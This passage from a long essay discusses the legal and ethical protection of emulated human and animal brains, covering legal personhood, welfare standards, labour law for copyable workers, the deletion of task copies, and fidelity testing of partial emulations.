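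The comparison with a hospital patient is less helpful here because no hospital can pause a patient until medicine improves. Suspending someone who is in constant distress and can't say what she wants might be kinder than running her, as long as somebody has set aside money to store, repair and restart her. Making a better version from the same brain is different because it might produce a healthy second person and leave the first in storage.

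### Muzyka's three options

An io9 article had already proposed seven rights for conscious human emulations in 2010. An emulation could refuse to be shut down, experimented on or edited. She could also read her own source code, decide whether to copy herself, keep her thoughts private and govern her own life. The list is almost the reverse of the Five Freedoms, because it gives her a veto over most of what a host might do to her but leaves out pain and who must pay for her electricity.

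Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, considers what legal status an uploaded person might have and describes three options.

1. *Property or remains.* Her owner could copy, rewind or erase her like any other data. Alternatively, the law could treat her as human remains, which people must not desecrate. Her family might then switch her on for birthdays and anniversaries and off again afterwards, which Muzyka thinks could drive anyone insane.
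2. *Some human rights without personhood.* The law would forbid harmful alterations, and her owner could dispose of her only when she had "expired" and only in the manner the law laid down. Muzyka likens this to the treatment of livestock. She would still have no autonomy, and he compares her to the Roman idea of a slave as a talking tool.
3. *Personhood.* Someone with an artificial arm is still a person, and so is someone with an implant that replaces a damaged part of the brain. Muzyka argues that a wholly artificial brain should make no difference either.

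Muzyka thinks legislators could plausibly choose the second option, because lawyers today tend to associate being human with having a body and human parents. He also notes that such beings could be economically useful in dangerous jobs that need human judgment. His description fits an animal welfare code applied to a human adult. The main difference from the mouse's position is that an owner can give a talking tool more complicated orders.

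If the original survives the scan, personhood could also take several forms. The copy could stay switched off until the original dies. It could be a legal minor for three to five years, with the original countersigning its decisions, although Muzyka notes that a five-year-old's copy would then come of age when the original was ten. Or it could be an adult from the start, with the original's surname and its own first name, like a grown-up child. This third form would suit the bookkeeper best, because it would protect her without first settling whether she is the same person as her original. But a grown-up child has no claim to a living parent's property, so she could start with no savings, even though running her would cost money every hour.

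### The genie's offer

In their 2015 defence of rights for artificial intelligences, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza considered someone who runs a conscious being inside a simulated world. He could adjust its personality, bring it back from the dead or undo its past by returning to a saved version. They concluded, in a passage that Chomanski quotes, that such a person would have "the obligations of a god". Those obligations come from his power, so the company would have them towards the mouse as well as the bookkeeper. The comparison to a god doesn't help with enforcing them, however.

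Chomanski, a philosopher in Poznań, starts from the same power and asks what would keep people from abusing it. He borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which *B* is vulnerable to *A* if three conditions hold:

- *B* lacks something she needs in order to flourish;
- she can get it only from *A*;
- *A* is free to withhold it.

Chomanski calls this "extreme vulnerability" and treats it as a matter of degree. *B* is less vulnerable if she needs the thing less, if several independent suppliers could provide it, or if *A* must have a good reason to refuse. The bookkeeper is highly vulnerable in all three respects, since she needs computing power to exist, gets it from one company and has no contract that forces the company to provide it. Friends and airline passengers are vulnerable too, but they usually chose to be, and not for their whole lives. Chomanski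 finds small children a closer comparison, although they become less vulnerable as they grow up.

He then asks whether it is wrong to create someone in this position. In his example, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. The genie will also put an undetectable device in the child's body. For the child's whole life, a man called Balthasar will be able to use the device to change the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or to kill the child instantly.

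In the first version, everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it, because nobody will misuse the device. In the second version, people are selfish and often enjoy cruelty, so the offer is clearly wrong. Regulators wouldn't help, since they would be just as cruel. The real world lies between the two. Chomanski concludes that making an emulation is easier to justify the more reliably institutions stop people from abusing their power over it.

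Cochrane's point about kind slave masters applies to the first case too, because the child is not free even if Balthasar is perfectly kind. Chomanski could answer that a decent life under a just Balthasar is still better than no life. That answer justifies the child's existence, but it doesn't justify letting Balthasar keep the device once the child has grown up and asks for it.

### Protection agencies for people, lawsuits for animals

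Chomanski doubts that governments would protect emulations well. He argues that officials are no more selfless than scientists, so companies might capture a licensing board. He cites research that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and reviews that found no good way to measure whether research ethics boards work. He objects to Sandberg's legal protection for hardware for the same reason, since imperfect people would have to enforce it. Voters could in theory hold those people to account, but Chomanski suspects that few would take the trouble.

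He prefers competition among private agencies, which human emulations could earn money to pay for protection. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each would be a potential customer, and unhappy emulations could switch agencies. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, and countries would offer good conditions to attract their taxes. If emulation preserves personal identity, people could sign up with an agency before their brains were scanned.

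This wouldn't work for the mouse, which can't compare agencies or sign a contract. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages. That would reward people for finding abuse but also give them a reason to want it to happen, so he imagines insurers working to limit such claims. A legislature would have to create this right, since American courts have repeatedly turned away people who tried to sue on behalf of elephants.

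#### What happens if she can't pay

Chomanski's plan for human emulations depends on their earnings. Suppose an emulated bookkeeper costs $10 an hour to run and $1 an hour to protect, so she needs to earn at least $11. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls the ease and speed of exact copying one of the most basic features of software. If another company starts a hundred copies of an equally good bookkeeper and charges $10 an hour for each, her customers will leave unless she lowers her price to $10, which would cover her running costs but leave nothing for her protection.

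An emulation would also be least able to pay an agency when she most needed one. If she is suspended, she earns nothing, and if her memory is badly damaged, she may not be able to work. Her host could also block the accounts her wages pass through. And if the law treats her as property, she can't own the money or hire anybody, so the plan requires her to already have the legal standing she may be trying to get.

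Switching agencies is also harder for an emulation than changing security firms is for a human. An agency that protects her against a dishonest host would probably keep a copy of her stored state, and when she leaves, she has no reliable way of knowing that the agency has destroyed it.

Choosing a country has a similar weakness, because countries can compete for companies as well as for emulations, and the companies would often have more money to offer than the emulations they host. Chomanski himself worries that some countries might narrow their definition of abuse to attract research, and admits he doesn't know how to prevent it.

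His evidence about governments is also one-sided. Weak results from child protection don't show that a market would do better, and nobody has tried a market in protecting emulations. Farm certification is an existing market in welfare standards, and the Farm Animal Welfare Council found little documented evidence that it had improved animals' lives.

Competition would still help, since Chomanski's definition correctly implies that the bookkeeper is safer when a second host could take her. The law could let her keep her choice of agency but make hosts pay for it, through a fee for each emulation they run or store. The company with the hundred copies would then have to pay for their protection too, and couldn't undercut her by leaving them unprotected. A government would have to collect the fee, which brings back some of the officials Chomanski distrusts, but collecting a fee gives them far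 less power over her than deciding how she should live.

His division between the two kinds of emulation doesn't quite work either. Like the mouse, the bookkeeper can't call an agency while she is suspended, so she needs the animal's remedy, a lawsuit brought by someone else, as well as her own.

### Welfare, rights and rank

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) separate questions about the welfare of digital minds in general from questions about their rights. The welfare questions are how to protect these minds, which of them people may create, and what to do when nobody knows whether they are conscious. They also list possible rights against torture, to wages and property, to make contracts and to sue, along with political rights, but don't say which of these the law should grant. Since the distinction is between kinds of protection, one being could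 have both.

Their list also includes a right to be turned off on request, whereas the io9 author's list has a right *not* to be shut down. The bookkeeper needs both, since a host that could refuse to shut her down could keep her in misery for ever. The mouse can't use either right, so someone else has to decide when its life has become too bad to continue.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that owners will design digital minds for profit, much as breeders have produced chickens that reach market weight in about seven weeks. Developers might also train these minds to prefer servitude or to deny that they are sentient. An emulated person starts with a human's preferences, so her host would have to edit her to get the same result.

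In 2026 the economist Robin Hanson predicted that people would treat digital minds as either tools or companions, perhaps with a series of ranks in between. He expects owners to want the freedom to work tools hard and delete them, and the public to demand respectful treatment for companions. A mind would have to meet costly conditions to qualify for a higher rank, which would discourage companies from making many such minds. Designers would then make tools look and act like tools, and few people would ask whether the appearance was accurate. Hanson compares this to American animal law, which requires humane slaughter for most livestock but not for poultry. He thinks accidents of history explain such rules at least as well as principle does.

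This is a forecast rather than a recommendation, and it seems quite plausible. A host would have trouble turning the bookkeeper into a tool without damaging the abilities it wanted to sell, but it could easily change what her customers see. If they send her receipts and get back a finished spreadsheet, with no name or voice attached, they will probably think of her as accounting software.

### Separate laws

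The main argument for separate laws is that the bookkeeper can consent, make claims and sign contracts, and the mouse can't. A right to refuse experiments would give control over the mouse's life to whoever the law allowed to refuse on its behalf, which might be an abolitionist, a rival laboratory or an employee of the host. Rules that work well for the mouse would also be wrong for the bookkeeper, who may not want her grief removed.

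A single standard would also be hard to set at the right level. If it banned all experiments without consent, nobody could experiment on an emulated mouse, and laboratories would probably keep using live ones. Animal abolitionists would want to ban both. If legislators relaxed the standard so that research could continue, the bookkeeper would lose protection she had as a biological human. A single standard is riskier for her than for the mouse, because a legislature is more likely to lower her protection than to give a mouse human rights.

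### One law

One argument for a single law is that human and animal emulations would depend on hardware in the same way. A company running both would have the same powers over each, and both would stop if it went bankrupt. Inspectors would need the same skills and equipment to protect them, including edit records that the company can't alter and a safe place to keep stored states. Chomanski suggests looking for secret emulation laboratories by monitoring energy use, which might reveal that someone is running a very large model but not whether it came from a human or an animal brain.

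Separate laws would also give hosts an incentive to pass human emulations off as animals. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) warns that it would be "far too easy" to dismiss a human emulation as non-human and then put it through experiments that cause suffering. The incentive would grow with the difference in cost between the two regimes. If the human rules require hearings, lawyers and a guaranteed host, while the animal rules require a clean virtual cage and an annual inspection, a company would save money on every person it reclassified.

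A company might not have to lie to get a human emulation regulated under animal rules. It could disconnect an emulated bookkeeper from the software that produces her speech and register what remains as a "cortical model" for testing drugs. An animal inspector would check whether the model was in pain but might have no reason to ask what it would say if it could speak.

A legislature with separate laws could reduce this danger by classifying emulations by origin instead of behaviour. Any emulation made from a human brain would count as a person unless a tribunal decided otherwise, and a host could never change an emulation's class by removing one of its abilities. This would cover the case of the disconnected bookkeeper if the scan records had not been falsified. Emulations of damaged or partial brains would need further rules.

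### A shared floor, with self-government above it

A third design would give every emulation that might be conscious the same basic protection, and add self-government for those able to use it. The basic protection would limit suffering, require hosts to provide adequate computing power and record every edit, and allow inspections and lawsuits by outsiders. The mouse would have only this protection, while the bookkeeper would also have the right to refuse treatment, choose her host, make contracts, sue and help write the rules.

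This keeps the practical advantages of a single law without pretending that a mouse can consent. It also reduces the harm if a host mislabels someone, because she would still be protected against suffering, and the mice's inspector would visit her too. The bookkeeper might still dislike sharing a rule with a mouse. But fire regulations protect both the people and the dogs in a building, and nobody finds that insulting, because the people can still decide for themselves whether to live there.

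For the design to work, the bookkeeper must be able to waive some of her own minimum protections, and someone independent must check any waiver that saves her host money. No one should be able to waive the mouse's minimum protections.

Second, the floor must be high enough to matter. A farmer can often defend an animal's suffering by pointing to the cost of preventing it, but a host rarely can, since reducing an emulated mouse's pain costs almost nothing. The exception is research on pain itself, where the law could allow mild or brief pain under the Three Rs and ban severe pain completely. The ban would prevent some useful experiments, and researchers might object that live mice will suffer instead. That objection has some force while other laws still allow those experiments on live mice, so the legislature should apply the same ban to both.

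A minimum standard that only prevents suffering would still allow painless deletion, just as the Five Freedoms allow humane slaughter. A legislature might accept that for the mouse, but the same standard would allow the bookkeeper to be killed, especially if her host had registered her as an animal. The ban on deletion should therefore cover every emulation made from a human brain, including those that are suspended or too badly damaged to govern themselves. Only an emulated person who is capable of making the decision should be able to request her own deletion.

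The law must also not require an emulation of an adult to prove that she is fit to govern herself, because her host could tire, slow or edit her before the test. She should have the right to govern herself from the start, with help if she needs it. Political rights are the likely exception. Bostrom and Shulman point out that current human norms will not always suit digital minds, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of voting. If each running copy had one vote, whoever copied themselves fastest would win elections.

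Suppose the company has disconnected the bookkeeper's speech and registered her as a cortical model. Under the third design, an inspector checking the mice would also have to trace each model on the servers to the scan it came from. If he found a human scan, he would have the company reconnect her speech on a machine it didn't control, and he would ask her what she wanted.

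## Labour law for workers who can be copied

If the law let the emulated bookkeeper govern herself, she would still need money for hardware and electricity, and would probably have to earn it. Labour law helps people who need their wages more than any one employer needs their work, but it was written for employers who could not copy their best worker in a few minutes.

### Why copying pushes wages towards the cost of hardware

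In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) uses standard economics to describe a lightly regulated world in which emulations do most of the work. If a skilled emulation earns more than her hardware costs to rent, somebody can profit by copying her. Each new copy makes her skill less scarce, and copying stops only when one more copy would earn no more than its own running costs. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware by the time 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs.

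In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divides an emulation's wage into three parts: the cost of the hardware, the worker's share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. Copying almost eliminates the training share. If training a bookkeeper costs $1 million and 8,000 copies split the cost, each owes $125.

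Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, reaches much the same result, but he expects the copies' demand for computing to raise the price of computing until it meets the falling wage. The owners of the computers would then gain much of what the workers lost.

Some readers find the prospect of subsistence wages frightening. Hanson replies that nearly everyone lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a poor emulation need not be hungry, ill or in pain. He is right about the pain, but an emulation on a subsistence wage would be short of time, because she has to pay for every hour she runs, including hours when she isn't working.

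Hanson also assumed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. He told io9 that, at the pace of the previous twenty years, machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas. That forecast now looks much too slow. If ordinary software can keep accounts for less than the cost of the bookkeeper's hardware, she will need public support, because labour law can help her only if employers still want something she can do.

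### Eight thousand copies or two thousand

Suppose hardware costs $2 an hour, and the *n*th worker's hour is worth 10 − *n*/1000 dollars to employers. The first worker's hour is worth almost $10 and the 5,000th worker's is worth $5. The value falls because other things that employers need, such as customers and land, don't multiply with the workers. (Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same point about AI workers.)

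If anyone may make copies, copying stops at 8,000 workers, when the hourly wage, 10 − *n*/1000 dollars for *n* workers, falls to $2. Each worker spends all of that on hardware. Employers gain $32,000 an hour, the difference between what the work is worth to them and what they pay for it.

With a minimum wage of $8 an hour, copying stops at 2,000 workers, because the next worker's hour is worth less than $8. Each worker has $6 an hour left after paying for her hardware, or $12,000 an hour in total, while the employers' gain falls to $2,000 an hour. The law therefore moves a lot of money from employers to workers, but it also prevents 6,000 copies from existing, and the $18,000 an hour of value they would have added is lost.

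It isn't clear that these 6,000 have lost anything, since none of them was ever alive to be deprived of a job or a life. If a law can be bad only by being bad for someone, this one has no victims. But a legislator who thinks that extra lives worth living make the world better may count the 6,000 missing lives as a serious drawback, provided that life on $2 an hour would be worth living. That view implies that a large enough population whose lives were barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives were happy, an uncomfortable consequence that Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, recalls from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The wage example can't settle this dispute, because it measures only money.

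If a legislature sets the minimum wage after employers have made all 8,000 copies, 6,000 running people lose their jobs and can no longer pay for their hardware. The legislature should therefore set the minimum before mass copying begins, or pay to keep the surplus workers running.

An employer would also have a strong reason to cheat. A hidden copy added just after the 2,000th worker would produce almost $8 of work an hour and cost $2. Hanson told io9 that people would evade a high minimum wage more eagerly than a low one, and that stopping them might take "draconian" enforcement. Countries without a minimum wage would also have cheaper labour. Shulman thinks an economy of willing, disposable copies might double every few weeks, so other countries would drop their rules or lose power to the country that had it.

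Shulman's own paper contains a partial answer. Rival countries could run joint inspection teams of copied officials and regularly restore each official to an earlier saved state, so that she couldn't pass on a country's secrets. This might make a treaty on copying enforceable. But the inspectors would forget every inspection, so the treaty would depend on the kind of work it was meant to control.

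### Copies that last for one task

The example so far counts only working hours. Someone who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen still runs for all twenty-four, which costs $48 a day, or $6 for each hour worked. At a wage of $2 an hour, she can't rest at all. At $8 an hour, she has only $16 a day left, because running while she rests uses up most of what she earns above the cost of running while she works.

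An employer can avoid paying for rest by starting a copy in the morning and deleting her when the work is done. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work, often in tasks of about an hour. A copy who is deleted after eight hours of work costs a third as much per working hour as one who also rests for the other sixteen hours of the day, but the employer loses whatever the deleted copy learned.

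Shulman describes a more extreme version. The employer saves the worker's state often and finds the moment when she was at her best, perhaps mid-morning after a good night's sleep. For each short task, it starts a copy from that moment and deletes her as soon as she finishes. Shulman thinks that having every task done by someone fresh and alert could multiply output several times over, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of people. An employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performer and delete the rest.

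Most people would object to being ended every evening, so employers would copy those who didn't, without needing to threaten or edit anybody. Suppose one good bookkeeper in a thousand sincerely doesn't mind. If an employer makes 8,000 copies of her, its whole workforce is content, and a bookkeeper who wants to survive costs three times as much to employ. Shulman argues that workers who care about their own survival could be priced out of existence this way. Hanson doesn't take the point far enough, according to a review of his book at Econlib (2016). The reviewer argues that if employers can choose from all of humanity, they will mostly copy "robot-like" workaholics who serve without complaint, and the rich social life Hanson describes would largely disappear.

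Bostrom and Shulman's warning about compliant copies applies here because each copy's consent may be genuine. Employers should therefore have to provide rest even to workers who would give it up, just as they must put guards on machines. Workers could still spend their rest as they liked.

### Forced labour and debt

The main treaty is the *Forced Labour Convention* (1930) of the International Labour Organization (ILO), now the United Nations' labour agency. It defines forced labour as work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" and for which that person has not volunteered. States must make forced labour a crime and strictly enforce adequate penalties, so the treaty reaches private employers through domestic law.

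The original text also shows how long a temporary rule can last. It let governments, chiefly colonial ones, keep using forced labour for public purposes during a transition. They could force only able-bodied men aged about 18 to 45 to work, for at most 60 days a year, and had to give them a weekly day off. This was a welfare code for forced labourers, and like the slave codes it set no date for the practice to end. The ILO removed these provisions through a protocol in 2014.

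If a court accepts that the bookkeeper is a person, an employer that threatens to delete, slow or edit her unless she works is plainly using forced labour. The harder case is an employer that stops paying for her hardware if she stops working. Any employer may stop paying someone who stops work, and that isn't usually a penalty in law. But if the employer also refuses to release her stored state, she can't take her labour elsewhere. According to *Forced labour*, a reference entry on business ethics, "penalty" covers psychological coercion and keeping someone's identity papers. Withholding the only record from which anyone can run her is much worse than withholding her passport.

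The treaty's second condition, that the worker hasn't offered herself voluntarily, would be difficult to prove if her employer had made her willing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma whose makers shape her attitudes by deceiving her, making her suffer and erasing unwelcome thoughts, then rent her out unpaid. Emma may say that she loves filing tax returns, but Bradley and Saad argue that she is exploited because she never freely agreed to the conditions and the company controls her completely. A court could reach the same conclusion by disregarding willingness that the employer produced. It couldn't use that argument for a worker who was already obliging before she was scanned, so compulsory minimum conditions, such as rest, would matter.

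Debt could keep a worker in a job as effectively as a threat. Suppose the bookkeeper starts work owing $125 for her training. She earns $2.10 an hour, and her hardware costs $2 an hour whether she works or rests. Working without a break, she can put ten cents an hour towards the debt and clear it in 1,250 hours. Every hour of rest adds $2 to the debt, which takes another twenty hours of work to repay. If she works eight hours a day and rests for sixteen, her debt grows by more than $31 a day.

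A 1956 treaty on practices similar to slavery prohibits debt bondage, which it defines as pledging someone's services as security for a debt when the value of the work doesn't go towards paying off the debt, or when the length and nature of the work aren't limited. The bookkeeper's employer could show that it credited every cent, but not that her service had a limit, so the treaty prohibits this arrangement. The definition also covers a debtor who pledges the services of "a person under his control", which would stop an original from borrowing against the labour of her future copies.

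A ban on slavery might be easier to enforce when wages are low. Hanson argues that slavery yields little profit near subsistence, because an owner must pay for the hardware just as a free worker would. In the example, hardware costs $2 an hour, so an owner gains nothing from a worker who earns $2 but gains $6 an hour from one who earns the $8 minimum. A minimum wage therefore makes stolen copies more valuable. But Hanson's argument leaves out that an owner, unlike an employer, could force workers to undergo repeated deletion. If Shulman is right that this multiplies output, an owner could profit from it even at a subsistence wage, whenever there weren't enough volunteers.

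### Working hours, and how to avoid them

A limit on working hours must be measured in the time the worker experiences, like the limit on isolation. Hanson expects a typical office emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a biological person. At that speed, an emulation working an eight-hour shift measured in ordinary time would experience 8,000 hours of work, or 333 days without a break. A shift that lasted eight hours for the emulation would take about 29 seconds of ordinary time.

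A limit on working hours doesn't protect copies made for a single task, even if the hours are measured by the right clock, because a company that deletes every copy after an hour never breaks an eight-hour limit. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma does paperwork best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is back from a nice holiday, so the company keeps returning her to states like that. If an inspector asked about her hours, she would sincerely say that she had an easy life.

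A better law would require anyone who starts a copy to pay to keep her running for two hours of rest for every hour she works. The employer's cost per working hour would rise from $2 to $6, and unrestricted copying would stop at 4,000 workers instead of 8,000. More importantly, employers would no longer save money by deleting a copy after her shift.

### Quitting when the employer owns the hardware

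Most labour rights depend on the right to leave, because a worker who can leave doesn't have to put up with a bad employer until an inspector arrives. An emulated bookkeeper whose employer owned her hardware could resign, but she would stop running when her notice took effect.

She could rent space elsewhere if she had savings. Running for a month costs $1,440. If she worked eight hours a day at the minimum wage of $8 an hour, she would need ninety days to save that much after paying her running costs, and at $6 an hour or less she could never save it. It would be better if the law barred her employer from also being her host. Where that isn't practical, the employer should have a host's duty to keep her running until another host takes over.

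An emulated worker's resignation must cover her stored states, so that a former employer can't run an earlier version of her that hadn't yet decided to leave.

The employer might object that she is leaving with training it paid for. Bostrom and Shulman think some restriction may be needed on individual copies selling the valuable skills they have, since otherwise nobody would pay to develop those skills. That concern is reasonable, but it supports a claim for money rather than a power to keep her. Her share of the training cost in the example is $125, which a new employer could easily pay.

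Copies could also bargain together. Hanson calls all the copies of one original a "clan", and expects clans to negotiate and invest for their members. Suppose every worker in the example is a copy of the bookkeeper, and each works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. If they refuse to allow more than *n* copies, together they clear *n*(4 − *n*/1000) dollars an hour after paying for work and rest. That total is highest at 2,000 copies, when the wage is $8. A union that controlled copying would therefore reach the same result as the minimum wage without a statute. Shulman likewise expects a group with shared, stable values to limit its own numbers for profit.

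A union of one bookkeeper's copies would fail if copies of another bookkeeper offered to work for less. It would also struggle if the employer had stored an earlier state of the bookkeeper and could run new copies from it to break a strike, though these copies might well soon join the strike if they were told about it. The union could also become as demanding of its members as an employer. Shulman's "superorganisms" are groups whose members give up their lives for a common aim, so a copy needs a right to refuse the demands of her fellow copies as well as those of her employer.

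### Terms signed before the scan

In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin examined the contract problem through the television comedy *Upload*. In the show, a company called Horizen scans dying people and runs them in a virtual resort. Nathan, the hero, accepts its terms on a hospital trolley, giving up the right to own property, make contracts or sue. His girlfriend, who pays the bills, decides what he wears and eats. If the subscriber stops paying, Horizen can delete the upload.

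Marinotti and Lubin argue that existing law could produce this kind of servitude without anyone intending it. In California, pressure and surprise don't invalidate a standard-form contract unless its terms are also unfairly harsh. A court that doesn't regard an upload as a person might conclude that the terms treat nobody harshly. Copyright law would then deny the upload ownership of what it creates. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings. A court in Shenzhen recognised copyright in stories produced by Tencent's program Dreamwriter, but gave it to Tencent.

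Their account of the danger is persuasive, but it overstates the contract's role. Only a legal person can be a party to a contract, so Nathan's signature doesn't really bind the upload. Horizen controls the upload because the law treats him as its property, and it would have the same control if Nathan had signed nothing. Under the American copyright rule, nobody would own the upload's stories, including Horizen, but Horizen could still sell them because it controls the server.

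If the law recognises the bookkeeper as a person, the original's signature does little to bind her, for the same reasons as in research. She either never signed or, if the original's signature counts as her own, may change her mind. English and American courts generally refuse to order people to perform contracts of personal service, even ones they signed themselves. But courts can award damages, and for a bookkeeper on a subsistence wage, a large award would be another debt she could never repay. A statute should therefore cancel any term in which an original promises her copies' labour, along with any compensation for breaking it.

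### Is ending a task copy a killing?

The hardest case for the rule about signatures is a copy who agreed an hour ago to be ended. Suppose the bookkeeper decides at nine o'clock to make a copy who will finish the tax returns and be ended at five. She knows she may find herself to be the copy, so her consent is better informed than any a dying volunteer has given for somebody else.

Hanson expects emulations to see the end of such a copy as "a part of them they choose not to remember", and not as death. On this view, the bookkeeper lives on and loses only one dull afternoon. Hanson's own economics explains why emulations would come to believe this. Employers would copy the workers who felt this way, and the rest would find little work. Agreement among a billion copies would therefore be very weak evidence that they were right.

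Philosophers who face no such pressure are divided. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that she dies. Deleting a task copy is different because nobody will remember the copy's afternoon, while the traveller arrives with all her memories. Shulman notes that the survey covered only a person's successors, not copies who exist side by side. Bradley and Saad regard each deleted copy of Emma as a distinct person who leaves no remnant, and think destroying her is a serious wrong unless something exceptional justifies it.

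In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. He thinks the destruction is worse the longer they took to create and the harder they are to replace. He argues that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, but that if another copy exists, deletion is "at worst like property damage", because someone can restore what was lost. Aaronson likes this rule because a court could apply it without deciding whether emulations are conscious.

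The rule is sensible for stored states, since it makes destroying somebody's only backup very serious. It also makes deletion worse as a copy diverges from the others, because more of her life is missing from any backup: one afternoon for the bookkeeper's copy, but ten years for a copy who has lived apart that long. But Aaronson measures the loss to the rest of society, whereas a copy who begs at five o'clock to go on living is concerned about her own loss. On his reasoning, shooting a biological woman who had an up-to-date duplicate would also be close to property damage, and few people would accept that.

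Kent asks whether duplicates add value. In his thought experiment, programmers can emulate a dying 21-year-old called Alice *N* times, or emulate *N* different people once each. The emulations are isolated from the world and from one another, and all of Alice's lives are identical. One intuition, which Kent calls "replication futility", is that running Alice's life again adds nothing. Another, "replication inferiority", is that it adds less than running someone else's. Kent leans towards the second, and thinks a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. Bostrom and Shulman disagree with both intuitions because they hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one.

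If Kent's intuitions are right, the 6,000 copies that the minimum wage prevented matter much less than 6,000 different people would. He argues that small differences don't change this, since a life with one slightly altered shade of red is worth almost the same as the original. But he admits that this raises the awkward question of how similar two lives must be before the second loses value, and that somebody might apply the answer to existing humans.

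His argument does much less to justify an employer deleting copies. It concerns copies of Alice that never diverge, whereas workers with different tasks start to diverge at once. It is also about whether to create a life, and a reason not to start a second copy isn't a reason to stop one who is already running and wants to continue. Replication futility, the claim that repeating a life adds nothing, becomes hard to believe when the life is bad, because it implies that torturing a second identical Alice would make the world no worse.

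The law could let the bookkeeper make a task copy without deciding which of these views is correct, provided the copy is free to change her mind at five o'clock. A copy who wants to continue could run slowly, which Hanson thinks would be very cheap because the cost of hardware is roughly proportional to speed. If running her at normal speed costs $2 an hour, running her at a thousandth of that speed would cost $17.52 a year, although she would experience less than nine hours of that year. Whoever started her should pay this until she finds work or another host. If Hanson is right about how copies will feel, almost all of them will choose to stop, and the rule will cost employers very little.

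## Partial, damaged, infant and part-human emulations: graded protection

The emulated workers in the labour examples were all healthy adults. Laboratories and hosts would probably also run models that are much harder to classify, such as these:

- A laboratory emulates only a woman's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes take in.
- A scan of a dying man misses many of his synapses, and his emulation wakes with no memory of his life.
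- Parents have a company scan the brain of their baby, who has just died. The company can run the emulation with its ability to learn switched on or off.
- A drug company replaces part of an emulated mouse's cortex with a copy of human cortex.

A law that recognised only people and animals would fit some of these emulations poorly. Graded protection could fit them better, but someone would have to find out what each emulation can feel and do, and the host would have a financial interest in the answer.

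### Tests of fidelity

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose tests of an emulation's "fidelity", or how closely it matches the person it copies. Some compare brain activity, such as how often neurons fire and how complex the network's response to a stimulus is. Others are psychological tests, such as solving mazes or remembering which letter appeared three steps back. Testers could also check personal memories and professional skills, for example by asking an emulated bookkeeper to describe her childhood kitchen and balance a ledger. The aim is for the emulation to match the original rather than to score well, so a faithful emulation of a dyslexic person will also be dyslexic.

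Linssen and Koene consider such tests necessary but not sufficient. Scientists haven't agreed which tests to include or what score is good enough. Becoming an emulation may change someone's personality and goals, which is a reason to test the emulation as soon as it first runs. If scanning kills the original person, researchers must test her beforehand, or they will have nothing to compare the emulation with.

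A more basic limitation is that fidelity is different from moral status. The man without memories would do badly on questions about his past, but he could still reason, make friends and object to being shut down. A perfectly faithful emulation of a visual cortex might feel nothing. A regulator would therefore need to know more than how faithful an emulation is.

For the man, it matters whether the microscope missed his synapses or the software failed to trace them. Linssen and Koene point out that missing connections could erase or distort memories, and that extra computing time brings smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. If the software failed, the company could try again as long as the original images still exist, but if the microscope missed the synapses, the memories are probably gone.

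The main question about an emulated visual cortex is whether a piece of brain can feel anything by itself. No test settles this, but an inspector can at least check whether the laboratory has connected the emulation to pain circuits or a body.

A baby has few skills or memories to test, so researchers could only compare the emulation with typical infants. They would also need to know whether the model can grow new connections, because without them it would stay a baby.

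The part-human emulated mouse has no original to compare it with. Researchers could run an unmodified emulated mouse on the same tasks to see whether the human tissue makes a difference, but this would mean creating a second emulated mouse.

### Brain tissue in a dish

Regulators already face an early version of this problem. Greely, a law professor at Stanford, uses the term "human brain surrogates" (2018) for the living models that scientists study because they can't do the same experiments on people. He later listed four kinds: genetically edited animals, animals with human brain cells, living human brain tissue kept outside the body, and neural organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. He worries that a good enough surrogate may deserve the protection that kept scientists from experimenting on people. Testing painkillers on an emulated person raised the same dilemma.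 Greely's argument makes resemblance to a human brain the grounds for stricter control, but doesn't settle how much resemblance is enough.

One response is to use only models too simple to feel anything. Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, thinks it may be better to allow a more complete model under strict limits than to require a less useful one. That is reasonable for a brain organoid, but it would be a poor justification for experimenting on an emulated person.

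Jackson later chaired the working group behind *Neural organoids*, a report the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published in May 2026. The group found broad scientific agreement that present organoids, which are about the size of a lentil, are not sentient. It described them as models of the brain, not brains. Organoids fall outside Britain's Human Tissue Act because they grow outside the body, and no regulator is clearly responsible for them. The group thought legislation would be premature but wanted the government to keep the matter under review.

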